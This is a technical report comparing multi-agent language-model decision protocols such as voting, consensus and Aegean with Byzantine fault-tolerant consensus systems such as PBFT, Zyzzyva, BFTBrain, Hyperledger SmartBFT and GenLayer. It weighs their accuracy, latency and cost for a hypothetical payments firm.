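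With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge.

The results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter model support this rule much less. The table shows these results from Kaesberg's thesis, which also tests a judge and adds a set of hard maths problems. The single agent was instructed to reason step by step. The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which agents may vote for any number of answers, because it so often ended in a tie.

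| Test (% score) | Single agent | Voting | Consensus | Judge | Voting minus consensus, larger model | Voting minus consensus, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 | −2.6 | −4.9 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 | +13.5 | +13.1 |
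| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | −1.3 | +26.4 |
| Hard maths | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 | −11.2 | −1.3 |

The largest gain from voting, 26.4 points on murder mysteries, was an artifact of the smaller model's trouble following the prompt when it worked alone or under a consensus protocol. The gain disappeared with the larger model, which had no such trouble.

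With the larger model, voting beat consensus by an average of 4.4 points on the same three reasoning tests. Including the maths problems reduces that lead to 0.5 points, because consensus scored almost twice as high as voting on them. The advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks also shrank, from 2.8 points to 0.7.

Most of the remaining reasoning advantage comes from SQuAD 2.0, where agents look for an answer in a passage and must report when it isn't there. With the smaller model, voting did better when the passage contained the answer, and consensus did better when it didn't. Requiring more agents to agree helped further when the answer was missing. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that a plausible false answer can win a vote but is less likely to get past several agents in succession. The better protocol thus depended on whether the passage contained the answer, which a firm often can't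 know beforehand.

On five of the seven tests, all but SQuAD 2.0 and StrategyQA, the larger model scored higher as a single agent than under voting, consensus or a judge. Kaesberg's explanation is that larger models invent fewer facts, which leaves fewer mistakes for a group to correct, and that long discussions can drift from the question.

How agents exchanged ideas sometimes mattered more than how they reached a decision. On StrategyQA, with the smaller model, voting and consensus were only 0.2 points apart. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points when every agent wrote its own answer first and then saw only the others' answers from the previous round. Adding agents helped slightly, but adding rounds of discussion tended to hurt.

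Both Llama models are now old. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of four stronger models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents proposed answers and voted, and voting restarted whenever an agent proposed a new answer.

The group scored 87.4% on hard science questions, compared with 85.9% for the best single model, a difference of about three questions out of 198. The group scored 88.0% on following instructions and 68.3% on the MuSR reasoning stories, compared with 87.4% and 69.6% for the best single model. None of these differences is statistically significant. Gemini was the best single model on two tests and GPT-5 on the other, so a group could help a firm that doesn't know which model is best for a given task. However, the group did not differ significantly from GPT-5 on any test, so a firm that always used GPT-5 would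 have done about as well.

Tian and colleagues also found that agents follow one another when they can see votes as they come in. On the science questions, the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. Hiding the count until every agent has voted is an easy precaution for any kind of task.

### Predicting the best design from measurements

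Labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" may be too broad to predict much. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the best design from measurable properties of the task and the model. Their tasks take many steps and require tools, and the agents mostly divide the work instead of voting on one answer.

The experiments compared a single agent with four group designs. In the independent design, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an agent called the orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents debate until they agree, and the hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion. Every design had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a group could do less reasoning than an agent working alone.

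The table shows the best and worst reported group results, as changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best group result | Worst group result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
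| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average change across all the group designs and benchmarks was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses. Kim and colleagues attribute these differences to whether a task divides into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third assesses operations. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory.

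Financial analysis and Minecraft planning score almost the same for complexity on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1 (0.41 and 0.42), yet groups did far better than one agent on financial analysis and far worse on Minecraft planning. Complexity would not have predicted this difference, so a system that sends every complex case to a team, as MDAgents does, could make some results worse.

The independent design takes no vote, so its poor results are not evidence against majority voting. Kim and colleagues report that it amplifies errors 17.2 times, but this figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. By their measure of failed tasks, group designs multiplied the error rate by only about 1.1 to 1.3.

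The researchers fitted a statistical model to 260 combinations of benchmark, language model and design. Its inputs are the language model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. When fitted to only some of the combinations, it predicted the best design for 87% of the rest. Random choice would be right for 20%, and a model based only on the language model's ability was right for 54%.

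However, the unseen combinations came from the same six benchmarks. The statistical model could, for example, predict the best design for one language model on Minecraft planning using other language models' results on that benchmark. Each benchmark also has a different number of tools, so that number partly identifies the benchmark. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on a new benchmark is difficult. The 87% figure is therefore most relevant to a firm that wants to change language models on tasks it has already tested.

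They also propose a simple rule that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. The rule fits Minecraft planning and software repair, but not office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time but the decentralised group did slightly better. It matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks, although each result comes from only 20 tasks.

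The statistical support for the rule is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because one term in their model, the single agent's success rate, remained significant after they accounted for having only six benchmarks. That term shows only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for groups. Another term measures whether extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and it did not remain significant.

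### Evidence on novel tasks

The 45% rule also requires a success rate, which a firm can measure only on tasks it has already tried. The payments firm has a success rate for refunds but not for the access request, so this kind of predictor is least useful for the access request, where the firm most needs advice.

Two of Tuan's task classes, novel design and ambiguous requirements, might serve as stand-ins for novelty. In novel design, a protocol that drew on several proposals did best on each of the four models. Differences between protocols were statistically detectable on the three planned models, although synthesis and consensus finished close together. With ambiguous requirements, no model showed a detectable difference. But these classes may not match novelty well, because a task that calls for an original design can still resemble many that the agents have handled before, and an unfamiliar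 access request may look like an ordinary compliance check.

Difficulty is the other common stand-in for risk. *MDAgents* sorts cases by complexity, and Kaesberg and colleagues used benchmarks ranging from general knowledge to expert science. In their results, the advantage of consensus did not rise or fall steadily with difficulty. With the smaller model, it rose from 2.3 points on MMLU to 4.9 on the harder MMLU-Pro, then fell to 1.3 on GPQA.

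A task can also be difficult without being novel. A firm that has reviewed thousands of difficult fraud cases may know that its agents get 30% of them wrong, and it can use that error rate to choose a protocol.

None of these studies varies how much a task differs from the cases used to measure the agents' error rates. A researcher could do this by testing every protocol on ordinary refunds, then on refunds in an unfamiliar currency, disputed card payments and access requests. The results would show whether the best protocol for ordinary refunds was still the best for less familiar tasks, and how quickly the measured error rates became unreliable.

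The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are the closest match to a request that agents lack the evidence to judge. Requiring stricter agreement helped on those questions, which gives the payments firm some reason to demand more than a simple majority before it approves an unfamiliar access request. The evidence is weak because it comes from a small model reading short passages that were not necessarily unfamiliar.

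## Measured latency and cost, and systems that switch protocols automatically

Stricter agreement adds overhead through model calls, rounds and messages. Model calls cost money. Rounds add waiting time because each must finish before the next can start. Messages between machines use network and processor time. Byzantine-tolerant consensus mostly adds messages, which are by far the smallest overhead of the three.

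### Message time and model time

Kotla, Alvisi and colleagues (2007) timed PBFT and their own faster protocol, Zyzzyva, on a local network of Pentium 4 machines. With four replicas, both answered a request in roughly a millisecond or less. Language models are much slower. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* gives the time per round for a group of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

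| Questions | Fastest model | Median model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| AIME (competition maths) | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

Even on the easiest questions, the fastest model took over a thousand times as long as PBFT.

Consensus takes longer when replicas are far apart, but still much less time than a round of debate. In *BFTBrain*, Wu, Loo and colleagues (2024) ran replicas in Utah and Wisconsin, where a message and its reply took 38.7 milliseconds. PBFT needs five one-way messages in a row, counting the client's request and the reply, so a decision would take about 0.1 seconds if every message crossed between the two sites. For the transfer between two companies, dropping Byzantine tolerance would save about that much, while dropping one round of debate would save several seconds.

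Messages become expensive when a model has to read them. Seven PBFT replicas exchange 84 short messages per decision, none of which a model reads. If seven agents each read the other six agents' answers in a round of debate, the firm pays for 42 answers as model input. In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, a review of trading agents, Nguyen and Pham (2026) estimate that a seven-agent system costs $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision. A refund decision is probably simpler than a trading decision, but even the lower figure exceeds the 40 cents that the payments firm would lose on an average refund request.

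Byzantine tolerance also reduces throughput only slightly more than crash tolerance does, although the evidence is indirect. In tests by Kotla and colleagues, with requests in batches of ten, PBFT handled 59,000 requests per second and Zyzzyva 86,000. Zyzzyva's throughput was within 35% of that of a single server that did no coordination. A crash-tolerant protocol also has to coordinate, so on the same machines it would probably have been slower than the single server, and Zyzzyva would have trailed it by less than 35%. The requests in this test were empty, and the protocol accounts for a smaller share of the load when replicas do real work for each request.

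The difference in the number of machines is also modest. Tolerating one Byzantine fault takes four replicas, but only three need to run the application, the same number that a crash-tolerant protocol uses. The fourth only helps decide the order of requests.

### Extra agents, extra rounds and Aegean

Adding agents increases cost more than latency. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, expanding a group from three copies of Qwen3-8B to seven more than doubled the number of model calls started in each round, but the time per problem on school maths rose by only a third, from 3.6 to 4.8 seconds. Accuracy rose from 88.3% to 90%.

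A debate usually runs at the speed of its slowest agent, because every agent has to finish a round before the next one begins. Dropping the model that is most often slowest doesn't solve this, because the slowest model varies between rounds. On school maths, DeepSeek-R1 was the slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

The same paper introduces Aegean, a consensus protocol for agents that avoids waiting for stragglers:

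1. A leader sends the task to every agent and waits for answers from a majority.
2. It sends those answers, with their reasoning, to all the agents, and each agent writes a revised answer.
3. It again waits for only a majority. An answer becomes the candidate if enough agents give it, which by default means two out of three.
4. If the candidate keeps that support in the next round, the leader announces it and cancels any model calls still running.

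The table compares Aegean with a debate that waits for every agent. The times come from three commercial models, while the token counts may come from models that the researchers ran themselves. (A token is the unit of text, about three-quarters of a word, by which providers charge.)

| Questions | Time, waiting for all | Time, Aegean | Tokens, waiting for all | Tokens, Aegean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
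| School maths | 49.2 s | 8.0 s | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| General knowledge | 57.2 s | 13.8 s | 10,700 | 3,300 |
| Competition maths | 72.5 s | 26.4 s | 59,900 | 46,000 |
| Olympiad maths | 543.6 s | 198.8 s | 73,800 | 64,800 |

Aegean was about three to six times faster in this comparison, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the full debate's. The paper's headline twentyfold gain comes from an overloaded system. With one competition problem arriving every second and up to six rounds of debate, the queue grew until the average problem took 6,571 seconds, compared with 325 for Aegean. Limiting the debate to four rounds cut its time to 937 seconds. A firm with spare capacity would probably see the smaller gains of three to six times.

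Once two of three agents agree in a simple vote, the third cannot change the result, so stopping early does not reduce accuracy. In a debate, the third agent's reasoning might have changed the others' minds, which may explain the small loss of accuracy.

The experiments also measured how much time stricter agreement adds. When Aegean accepted the first answer that two of three agents shared, it scored 85% on school maths in 4.8 seconds per problem. Requiring the agreement to last for two rounds raised the score to about 98%. Requiring four rounds took 9.7 seconds and didn't raise the score further. With five models on olympiad problems, unanimity took 1,695 seconds and a majority of three took 1,346, and both scored about 43%. None of these groups contained a hostile agent, so the results don't show how much stricter agreement would help against one.

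Aegean tolerates only fail-stop faults, so a dishonest leader could announce any answer. It also requires a majority of agents to keep working, and is closer to crash-tolerant replication than to PBFT.

The proof that answers never get worse from round to round also relies on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. In the paper's test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition maths rose from 3% to 54.4% when it could read DeepSeek-R1's work. If the assumption held, Llama would have at least matched DeepSeek's 70%. The measured time savings don't depend on this assumption.

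### What delay costs in trading

For some decisions, waiting costs more than the model calls. Nguyen and Pham estimate that each round of debate between trading agents takes one to three seconds, and that the price can move against the trader by 5 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent) during two rounds. On a 100,000-dollar trade, that is a loss of 50 to 200 dollars, a hundred times their estimate for the model calls. On a 1,000-dollar trade, the two costs would be equal.

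The estimate looks high for a heavily traded share. If a share's price moves randomly, and typically by 1.5% over a trading day of six and a half hours, it typically moves about 2.4 basis points in six seconds, and the move is as likely to help the trader as to hurt. Larger losses are plausible when many traders react to the same news. The review contains no new measurements, so a trading firm would have to time its own orders.

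Nguyen and Pham also propose a breakeven test, under which agents should discuss a trade only if doing so improves the combined buying and selling price by more than twice the bid-ask spread (the gap between the prices at which others will buy and sell). But a single agent making the same trade would pay the same spread, so the spread matters to the comparison only if discussion leads to more trades. Otherwise the firm should compare the improvement in price with the losses from delay and the cost of the extra model calls.

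Most of the payments firm's decisions don't involve a changing price. Delaying the access request by a minute does almost no harm, unless engineers need the access to repair an outage.

### Corrections that arrive late

A firm can avoid waiting for checks by letting agents continue while a verifier works, but other agents may repeat a false claim or build on it before the correction arrives. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) describes how a late correction can also overshoot, because it responds to what an agent believed some rounds ago.

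In the simplest version of Itkin's model, an agent's error x changes from one round to the next according to

x(t + 1) = x(t) − βx(t − δ),

where β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. Suppose the true fraud risk of a payment is 40 out of 100, but an agent has put it at 50 for several rounds. The delay is two rounds and the strength is 0.8. The verifier still sees an error of 10 points, so it takes off 8 points in each of the next three rounds, and the estimate falls to 42, 34 and then 26. By the time the verifier reacts to the overshoot, the estimate is down to 24.4. It then swings up to 61.5, and later swings are larger still. With a strength of 0.3, the estimate never falls below 37 and settles at 40.

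The swings die out only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This threshold is 1 for a delay δ of one round, 0.618 for two rounds and 0.285 for five. Agents in a group also pull one another's estimates together. If their messages arrive as late as the verifier's corrections, the combined strength of the two pulls has to stay below the threshold.

If faulty agents keep pushing in one direction, the group settles some distance from the truth, and the weaker the correction, the larger the error.

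The threshold is exact for the equation, but Itkin has not shown that language models follow the equation when they check facts. In one experiment, ordinary code calculated the delayed correction, and the agents were told to follow it. On eight numerical questions, a longer delay made estimates vary more in five of the six models, and almost five times as much in Qwen3.6-35B. This shows that agents can pass on an unstable signal from outside, but not that ordinary fact-checking produces one.

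A larger test used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier. With immediate feedback, 59.8% of answers matched the reference on one set of questions and 78.1% on the other. With a five-round delay, the figures were 61.2% and 79.1%, so there was no clear difference. Agents also declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether their errors fluctuated more under the delay. A firm therefore has no basis for using 0.618 as a setting for its own agents. For a single consequential decision, such as the access request, it can avoid the problem by waiting for the check to finish before acting.

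### Fast paths with a fallback

Distributed systems have long had ways to run a slow or resource-intensive procedure only when they need it. Zyzzyva does this with a fast path. The primary puts a request in order and forwards it to the replicas, which execute it immediately, without first agreeing among themselves. If the client receives 3f + 1 matching replies, the request is complete after three one-way message delays. If only 2f + 1 to 3f match, the client sends proof of the matching replies back to the replicas and waits for 2f + 1 of them to acknowledge it.

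The measured number of matching replies thus determines whether a request takes the slower path. Zyzzyva's throughput is 45% higher than PBFT's when nothing goes wrong, but a single faulty replica is enough to force every request onto the slower path. Kotla and colleagues found that PBFT then outperformed Zyzzyva by 15% when both handled requests in batches of ten.

The fallback was also the weak part of the design. *The Next 700 BFT Protocols* (Guerraoui, Knežević and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Zyzzyva prototype did not fully implement it and that throughput could drop to zero under stress. *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Abraham, Gueta and colleagues, 2017) then showed that the protocol itself could violate safety with only four replicas and one or two changes of primary. Two of Zyzzyva's designers contributed to that note, ten years after the original paper.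 Operators have few chances to notice a fault in a fallback that seldom runs, so a firm that relies on one should deliberately trigger it from time to time.

Guerraoui and colleagues wanted to make such combinations easier to get right. In their approach, each part of a protocol handles requests only while certain conditions hold. When the conditions fail, that part stops and passes a signed history of requests to the next part, so that no completed request is lost. Their protocol Aliph has three parts, which it uses in a fixed order:

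- **Quorum** lets a client send its request straight to all the replicas, which reply at once. It needs only two one-way messages, but it works only if nothing fails and clients don't compete.
- **Chain** passes requests along a line of replicas. It can handle many competing clients, but not failures.
- **Backup** runs PBFT for a set number of requests, after which Aliph returns to Quorum.

The client again triggers the switch, by sending a "panic" message if it doesn't receive the replies it needs. Chain also hands over when only one client has been active for two seconds, since Quorum is then faster. Aliph's latency was up to 30% lower than that of earlier protocols, and its throughput was up to 360% higher. In a sister protocol with the same switching mechanism, a switch took between 19.7 and 29.2 milliseconds. Backup handles exponentially more requests each time it returns, so a persistent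 fault doesn't cause constant switching.

A firm could similarly start with two agents and bring in a larger group only if they disagree. But if the first two make the same mistake, they will agree and the larger group will never be brought in.

### Learning which protocol is fastest

Switching protocols in a fixed order is inflexible because the next one may not suit the new conditions. ADAPT (2015) instead predicts the best protocol. As Wu and colleagues describe it, one replica collects performance data, trains a model on it before deployment, and signals the other replicas when to switch. The version they tested measured the workload, such as the size and number of requests, but not signs of faults.

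BFTBrain chooses among six Byzantine-tolerant protocols a little less than once a second. Each replica measures the workload, how many messages arrive, how often a fast path succeeds and how long the leader waits between proposals. The replicas use a separate consensus protocol to agree on a set of 2f + 1 reports, then take the median of each measurement to limit the influence of false reports. Every replica trains the same small model on this data, so they all choose the same protocol. BFTBrain switches when its model predicts that another protocol will be faster, but it sometimes tries a less promising one in case the prediction is wrong.

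The table shows throughput with four replicas in one data centre, in requests per second.

| Protocol | No faults | One replica silent | Leader delays proposals by 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 9,133 | 10,303 | 989 |
| Zyzzyva | 13,664 | 1,025 | 988 |
| CheapBFT | 11,822 | 12,297 | 989 |
| Prime | 4,601 | 3,749 | 4,527 |
| SBFT | 11,067 | 2,920 | 989 |
| HotStuff-2 | 6,882 | 5,156 | 2,640 |
| BFTBrain | 13,100 | 11,803 | 4,329 |

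A different protocol was fastest in each condition, and BFTBrain came within about 4% of its speed every time. BFTBrain took between 49 seconds and 5.4 minutes to find the best protocol. In a separate test, it took 70 seconds to adapt to a condition the first time and two seconds when the same condition returned.

Over four hours of changing conditions, BFTBrain completed 18% more requests than HotStuff-2, the best fixed protocol, and 119% more than PBFT, the worst. It completed 14% more than ADAPT, which implies that ADAPT beat HotStuff-2 by only 3% or 4%. The researchers also used their own measurements to write a simple rule: use Prime when the leader is more than 20 milliseconds slow, and Zyzzyva otherwise. BFTBrain beat that rule by 43%, so the rule did about 17% worse than using HotStuff-2 all the time. Even a plausible switching rule, written by experts from good data, can do worse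 than not switching.

The payments firm would gain little from this kind of switching. Even the lowest throughput in the table, 988 requests per second, is more than three million decisions an hour, far more than its agents could handle. A leader's delay of 20 milliseconds would also be negligible compared with a model call of several seconds.

Zyzzyva, Aliph, ADAPT and BFTBrain all choose the fastest way to provide Byzantine tolerance, but none of them checks whether a decision needs it. BFTBrain's six protocols all tolerate f faulty replicas out of 3f + 1 in these tests, so a poor choice slows the service down without making it less safe. An attacker who controlled ADAPT's central replica could use false data to reduce the system's throughput by 55%. In a system that could turn Byzantine tolerance off, the same attack could remove that protection.

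Learning from experience would also be harder for such a system. BFTBrain can measure the effect of its choice on throughput within seconds, but a fraudulent transfer may not be discovered for weeks, and approving it doesn't reduce throughput. Experiments would be riskier too. If BFTBrain tries the wrong Byzantine protocol, service is slower for a second or so, but if the system tries a simple majority vote on the large transfer, the firm could lose the money.

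## What deployed systems use, and how they have failed

Engineers usually decide at design time whether a system will tolerate Byzantine faults, and the decision depends largely on who runs the machines. When one company runs all the machines, they mostly choose crash tolerance. Aircraft-control makers and companies that share a ledger have stronger reasons to plan for false messages.

### Inside one company

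Programs that keep track of a company's servers and databases mostly use Paxos or Raft, which are crash-tolerant protocols. Both require a majority of machines to store each new entry in a shared record. Lianza and Snook, in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, say these protocols perform better and are easier to understand than Byzantine-tolerant ones. They argue that a simple protocol with a known but rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to implement correctly.

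The history of Zyzzyva supports them, since researchers did not publish its safety flaw until ten years after the protocol itself. But implementations of simpler protocols have bugs too. Antithesis, which sells software testing, found bugs in Raft implementations with a test that it says a junior engineer could write in less than a day.

Lianza and Snook describe an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites. On 2 November 2020, its dashboard and API worked poorly for six hours and 33 minutes after a network switch partly failed. The switch stayed connected but dropped some of its traffic. If it had failed completely, its traffic would have moved to a partner switch.

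The fault affected three machines running etcd, a program that uses Raft to keep records consistent. Node 1 lost contact with node 3, the leader, but both could still reach node 2. A Raft node that stops hearing from its leader calls an election, so node 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. Elections block new entries, so the group could not record anything until the switch recovered, six minutes after it began to malfunction.

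Raft assumes that a machine is either available or unavailable, and that any information it gives is accurate. The first assumption failed because node 1 was reachable from node 2 but not from node 3. Lianza and Snook called this a Byzantine fault because the machines had conflicting views of the group. In a postscript, they report that other specialists considered it an omission fault, in which some messages go missing but none are false. Tolerating omission faults doesn't require a Byzantine protocol.

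A known extension of Raft, called pre-vote, would have prevented these elections. Before calling an election, a node must ask the others whether they would support it, and they refuse if they still hear from the current leader. Node 2 would have refused node 1, leaving nodes 2 and 3 to carry on as a majority of three. (Raft also needs a rule that a leader steps down when it loses contact with the majority. Otherwise, a leader that can reach only one node could stop that node from supporting a replacement.)

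Byzantine-tolerant consensus would probably have kept the group running too, since a single replica cannot force a change of leader in PBFT. But it would not have been worth adding a fourth machine and a more complex protocol for this fault, which pre-vote handles with three machines.

Most of the outage came from a separate defect, which forced the database management software to rebuild every other copy of the data whenever it replaced a main database. While etcd was rejecting new entries, two database clusters could not report that their main databases were healthy, so the software promoted a replacement in each and had to rebuild the other copies. One of the clusters handled logins and depended on an extra copy to share the load, and rebuilding that copy took hours. An ordinary crash of the main database would have triggered the same rebuild, whatever consensus protocol Cloudflare used.

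The software had treated missing information as evidence of a failure. The payments firm could make a similar mistake if it assumed that an agent had failed whenever its vote didn't arrive and automatically gave its authority to another agent, so for a large transfer it is safer to wait.

Cloudflare has since started building a new consensus service that still lacks Byzantine tolerance. *Introducing Meerkat* (Larisch, Halley and Leite) describes an experimental system meant to keep records consistent across more than 330 data centres. It tolerates f crashed machines out of 2f + 1 and guarantees correct results only if no machine is malicious.

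Meerkat instead removes the need for a leader. Larisch and colleagues report several incidents at Cloudflare in which a leader became unavailable. The time limit for replacing an unresponsive leader was hard to set because delays between data centres vary widely. If the limit is too short, machines keep replacing a working leader, and if it is too long, no machine can write to the record while they wait for a failed one. In Meerkat, any machine can add an entry, although this usually takes three round trips of messages, while a leader needs only one. The team has tested it with up to 50 replicas around the world but has not put it into production. For a company that controls all its machines, slow and unreachable ones have evidently caused more trouble than ones that send false messages.

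### Flight control

According to Lianza and Snook, Byzantine-tolerant consensus was first used in aircraft and spacecraft controls. These systems have to respond within strict time limits, so engineers build the consensus procedure into the control software. This makes the procedure hard to reuse in a general-purpose program such as etcd.

Redundant flight computers can disagree even when they all work properly. Suppose three computers read the same sensor and calculate how far to move the rudder, and a voting circuit uses the middle of the three results. If a loose connection leaves the sensor's signal halfway between 0 and 1, one computer may read it as 0 and another as 1, so they calculate different commands even though they run identical software. A monitor that shuts down any computer that disagrees with the others could then shut down a healthy one.

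The computers can avoid this by exchanging their readings and taking the middle value before they calculate. The exchange works like the one among four generals, with the sensor as commander and the computers as lieutenants.

Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) thought that many practitioners misunderstood Byzantine faults. Their paper for practitioners, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, illustrates these faults with failures that engineers had observed in real systems. Faulty hardware can cause such failures without any attacker, so a firm cannot rule them out just because it trusts everyone with access to its machines. The examples show that these failures happen but don't provide a rate that a firm could use in its own risk estimate.

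Agents could disagree for a similar reason if the payments firm updated its access policy while they were looking it up. The trusted collector can prevent this by sending every agent the same copy of the policy along with the request.

### Between organisations

Hyperledger Fabric is open-source software that lets a group of known organisations keep a shared ledger. Its users can choose between crash tolerance and Byzantine tolerance, and its documentation explains when each is appropriate.

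Hyperledger Fabric's *The Ordering Service* describes how a transaction reaches the ledger:

1. Computers belonging to the organisations named in a policy run the proposed transaction and sign the result. These signatures are endorsements.
2. A separate group of machines, the ordering service, puts endorsed transactions in order and packages them into blocks.
3. Every organisation's computers check that each transaction has the required endorsements and that they match. Transactions that fail the check stay in the record but have no effect.

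The ordering service only sets the sequence of transactions and doesn't check whether they are sensible. It is the part that can run on either Raft or SmartBFT, a Byzantine-tolerant protocol derived from PBFT. If every required organisation endorses a fraudulent payment, the payment goes through with either protocol.

SmartBFT is meant to stop a dishonest machine from showing different organisations different sequences of transactions. Suppose an account holds one million dollars and its owner signs two transfers of the full amount, one to company A and one to company B. Only the first transfer in the sequence is valid, because it empties the account. With Raft, a malicious ordering machine could show each company a record with that company's transfer first, so both would think they had been paid. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* gives this kind of double spending as the reason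 for adding Byzantine tolerance.

| | Raft | SmartBFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faults tolerated | Crashes of fewer than half the machines | Any behaviour by fewer than a third |
| Smallest group that tolerates one fault | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest group recommended for production | 5 | 7 |
| How a leader takes over | Election | Fixed rotation |
| Where a client sends a transaction | One machine | Every machine |

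The production figures allow for one machine to be down for maintenance while another fails. A group of four SmartBFT machines can tolerate only one faulty machine, so it exceeds its limit if one is down for maintenance and another turns malicious.

Clients of a SmartBFT service send each transaction to every machine, so that if a malicious leader ignores it, the other machines can replace that leader. With Raft, a service can acknowledge receiving a transaction and then lose it if the leader crashes at the wrong moment, so the client may have to send it again.

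LF Decentralized Trust acknowledges that SmartBFT uses more network capacity and takes longer than Raft. SmartBFT also handles only one block at a time, a limit its developers accepted to keep it simple. They measured 2,000 transactions per second with four machines, more than enough for occasional large transfers between companies.

Fabric's documentation recommends considering SmartBFT if "true decentralization is required" and fewer than a third of the parties running the ordering machines may be malicious or compromised. For the payments firm and its partner, that limit matters more than speed. To tolerate any one dishonest organisation, a network must give each organisation fewer than a third of the machines. Three such shares add up to less than the whole, so the network needs at least four organisations. The two companies would have to find at least two others, independent of both,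 that are willing to run machines.

Adoption has been slow. Work on SmartBFT began in 2019, and early adopters had it in production by 2022, when the Fabric community decided to include it in the main project. *The Ordering Service* still calls Raft the "go-to" choice for production, but that passage may be out of date, since it also describes Raft as a first step towards Byzantine tolerance. Stronger evidence is that Hyperledger Fabric's release notes list version 2.5, which has no Byzantine-tolerant option, as the long-term release for production users. Switching from Raft to SmartBFT requires upgrading every machine to version 3 and, according to Hyperledger Fabric's *Migrating from Raft to BFT*, having 3f + 1 ordering machines before the change.

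### Validators that use language models

GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses language models to make the judgments that Fabric leaves to its users. A contract on GenLayer can depend on a question such as whether a hurricane hit a given place. Validators, which are computers each with access to a language model, answer the question and vote.

GenLayer's *Optimistic Execution Agreeing on the Unagreeable* describes a network that picks five validators at random by default. One acts as leader and proposes a result. The others work through the question themselves and vote on whether the leader's result is acceptable, and a majority decides. GenLayer says validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another.

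Developers can require more than five validators for their contracts, at a higher price. A user who needs high reliability can also pay for every validator to take part. Developers and users can therefore match the size of the panel to the stakes, but they have to judge the stakes themselves.

Random selection creates a risk that a fixed group doesn't have. Even if few of the network's validators are hostile, a particular panel may contain a hostile majority. The table gives the binomial probability of this for a large network, assuming each validator is chosen independently.

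| Hostile share of the whole network | Hostile majority among 5 | Hostile majority among 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| One third | 21% | 12% |

If a fifth of the network were hostile, about one in seventeen five-member panels would have a hostile majority, even though a consensus protocol that included every validator could tolerate that share. This risk might be acceptable for a 20-dollar refund, but an attacker who could submit many large claims would only need to wait for a favourable panel.

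Appeals are GenLayer's main protection against a bad panel. Anyone can challenge a decision within a set period by putting up a bond, which they may lose if the challenge fails. The first appeal normally increases the panel from five members to eleven, and later ones enlarge it further. Unlike a rule that calls for more votes only when agents disagree, appeals can correct a unanimous mistake. But someone has to notice the mistake and be willing to risk the bond before the period ends, after which the decision is final.

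The value of an appeal also depends on who sits on the larger panel, which GenLayer describes in two ways. Its overview mentions a "fresh" set of validators, while GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes adding new validators to the original group. Suppose the first five validators all made the same mistake and stand by it, and each new validator would independently err 20% of the time. A fresh panel of eleven would reach the wrong majority in about 1% of cases. If six new validators joined the original five, all six would have to be right to outvote them, and in 74% of cases at least one would be wrong.

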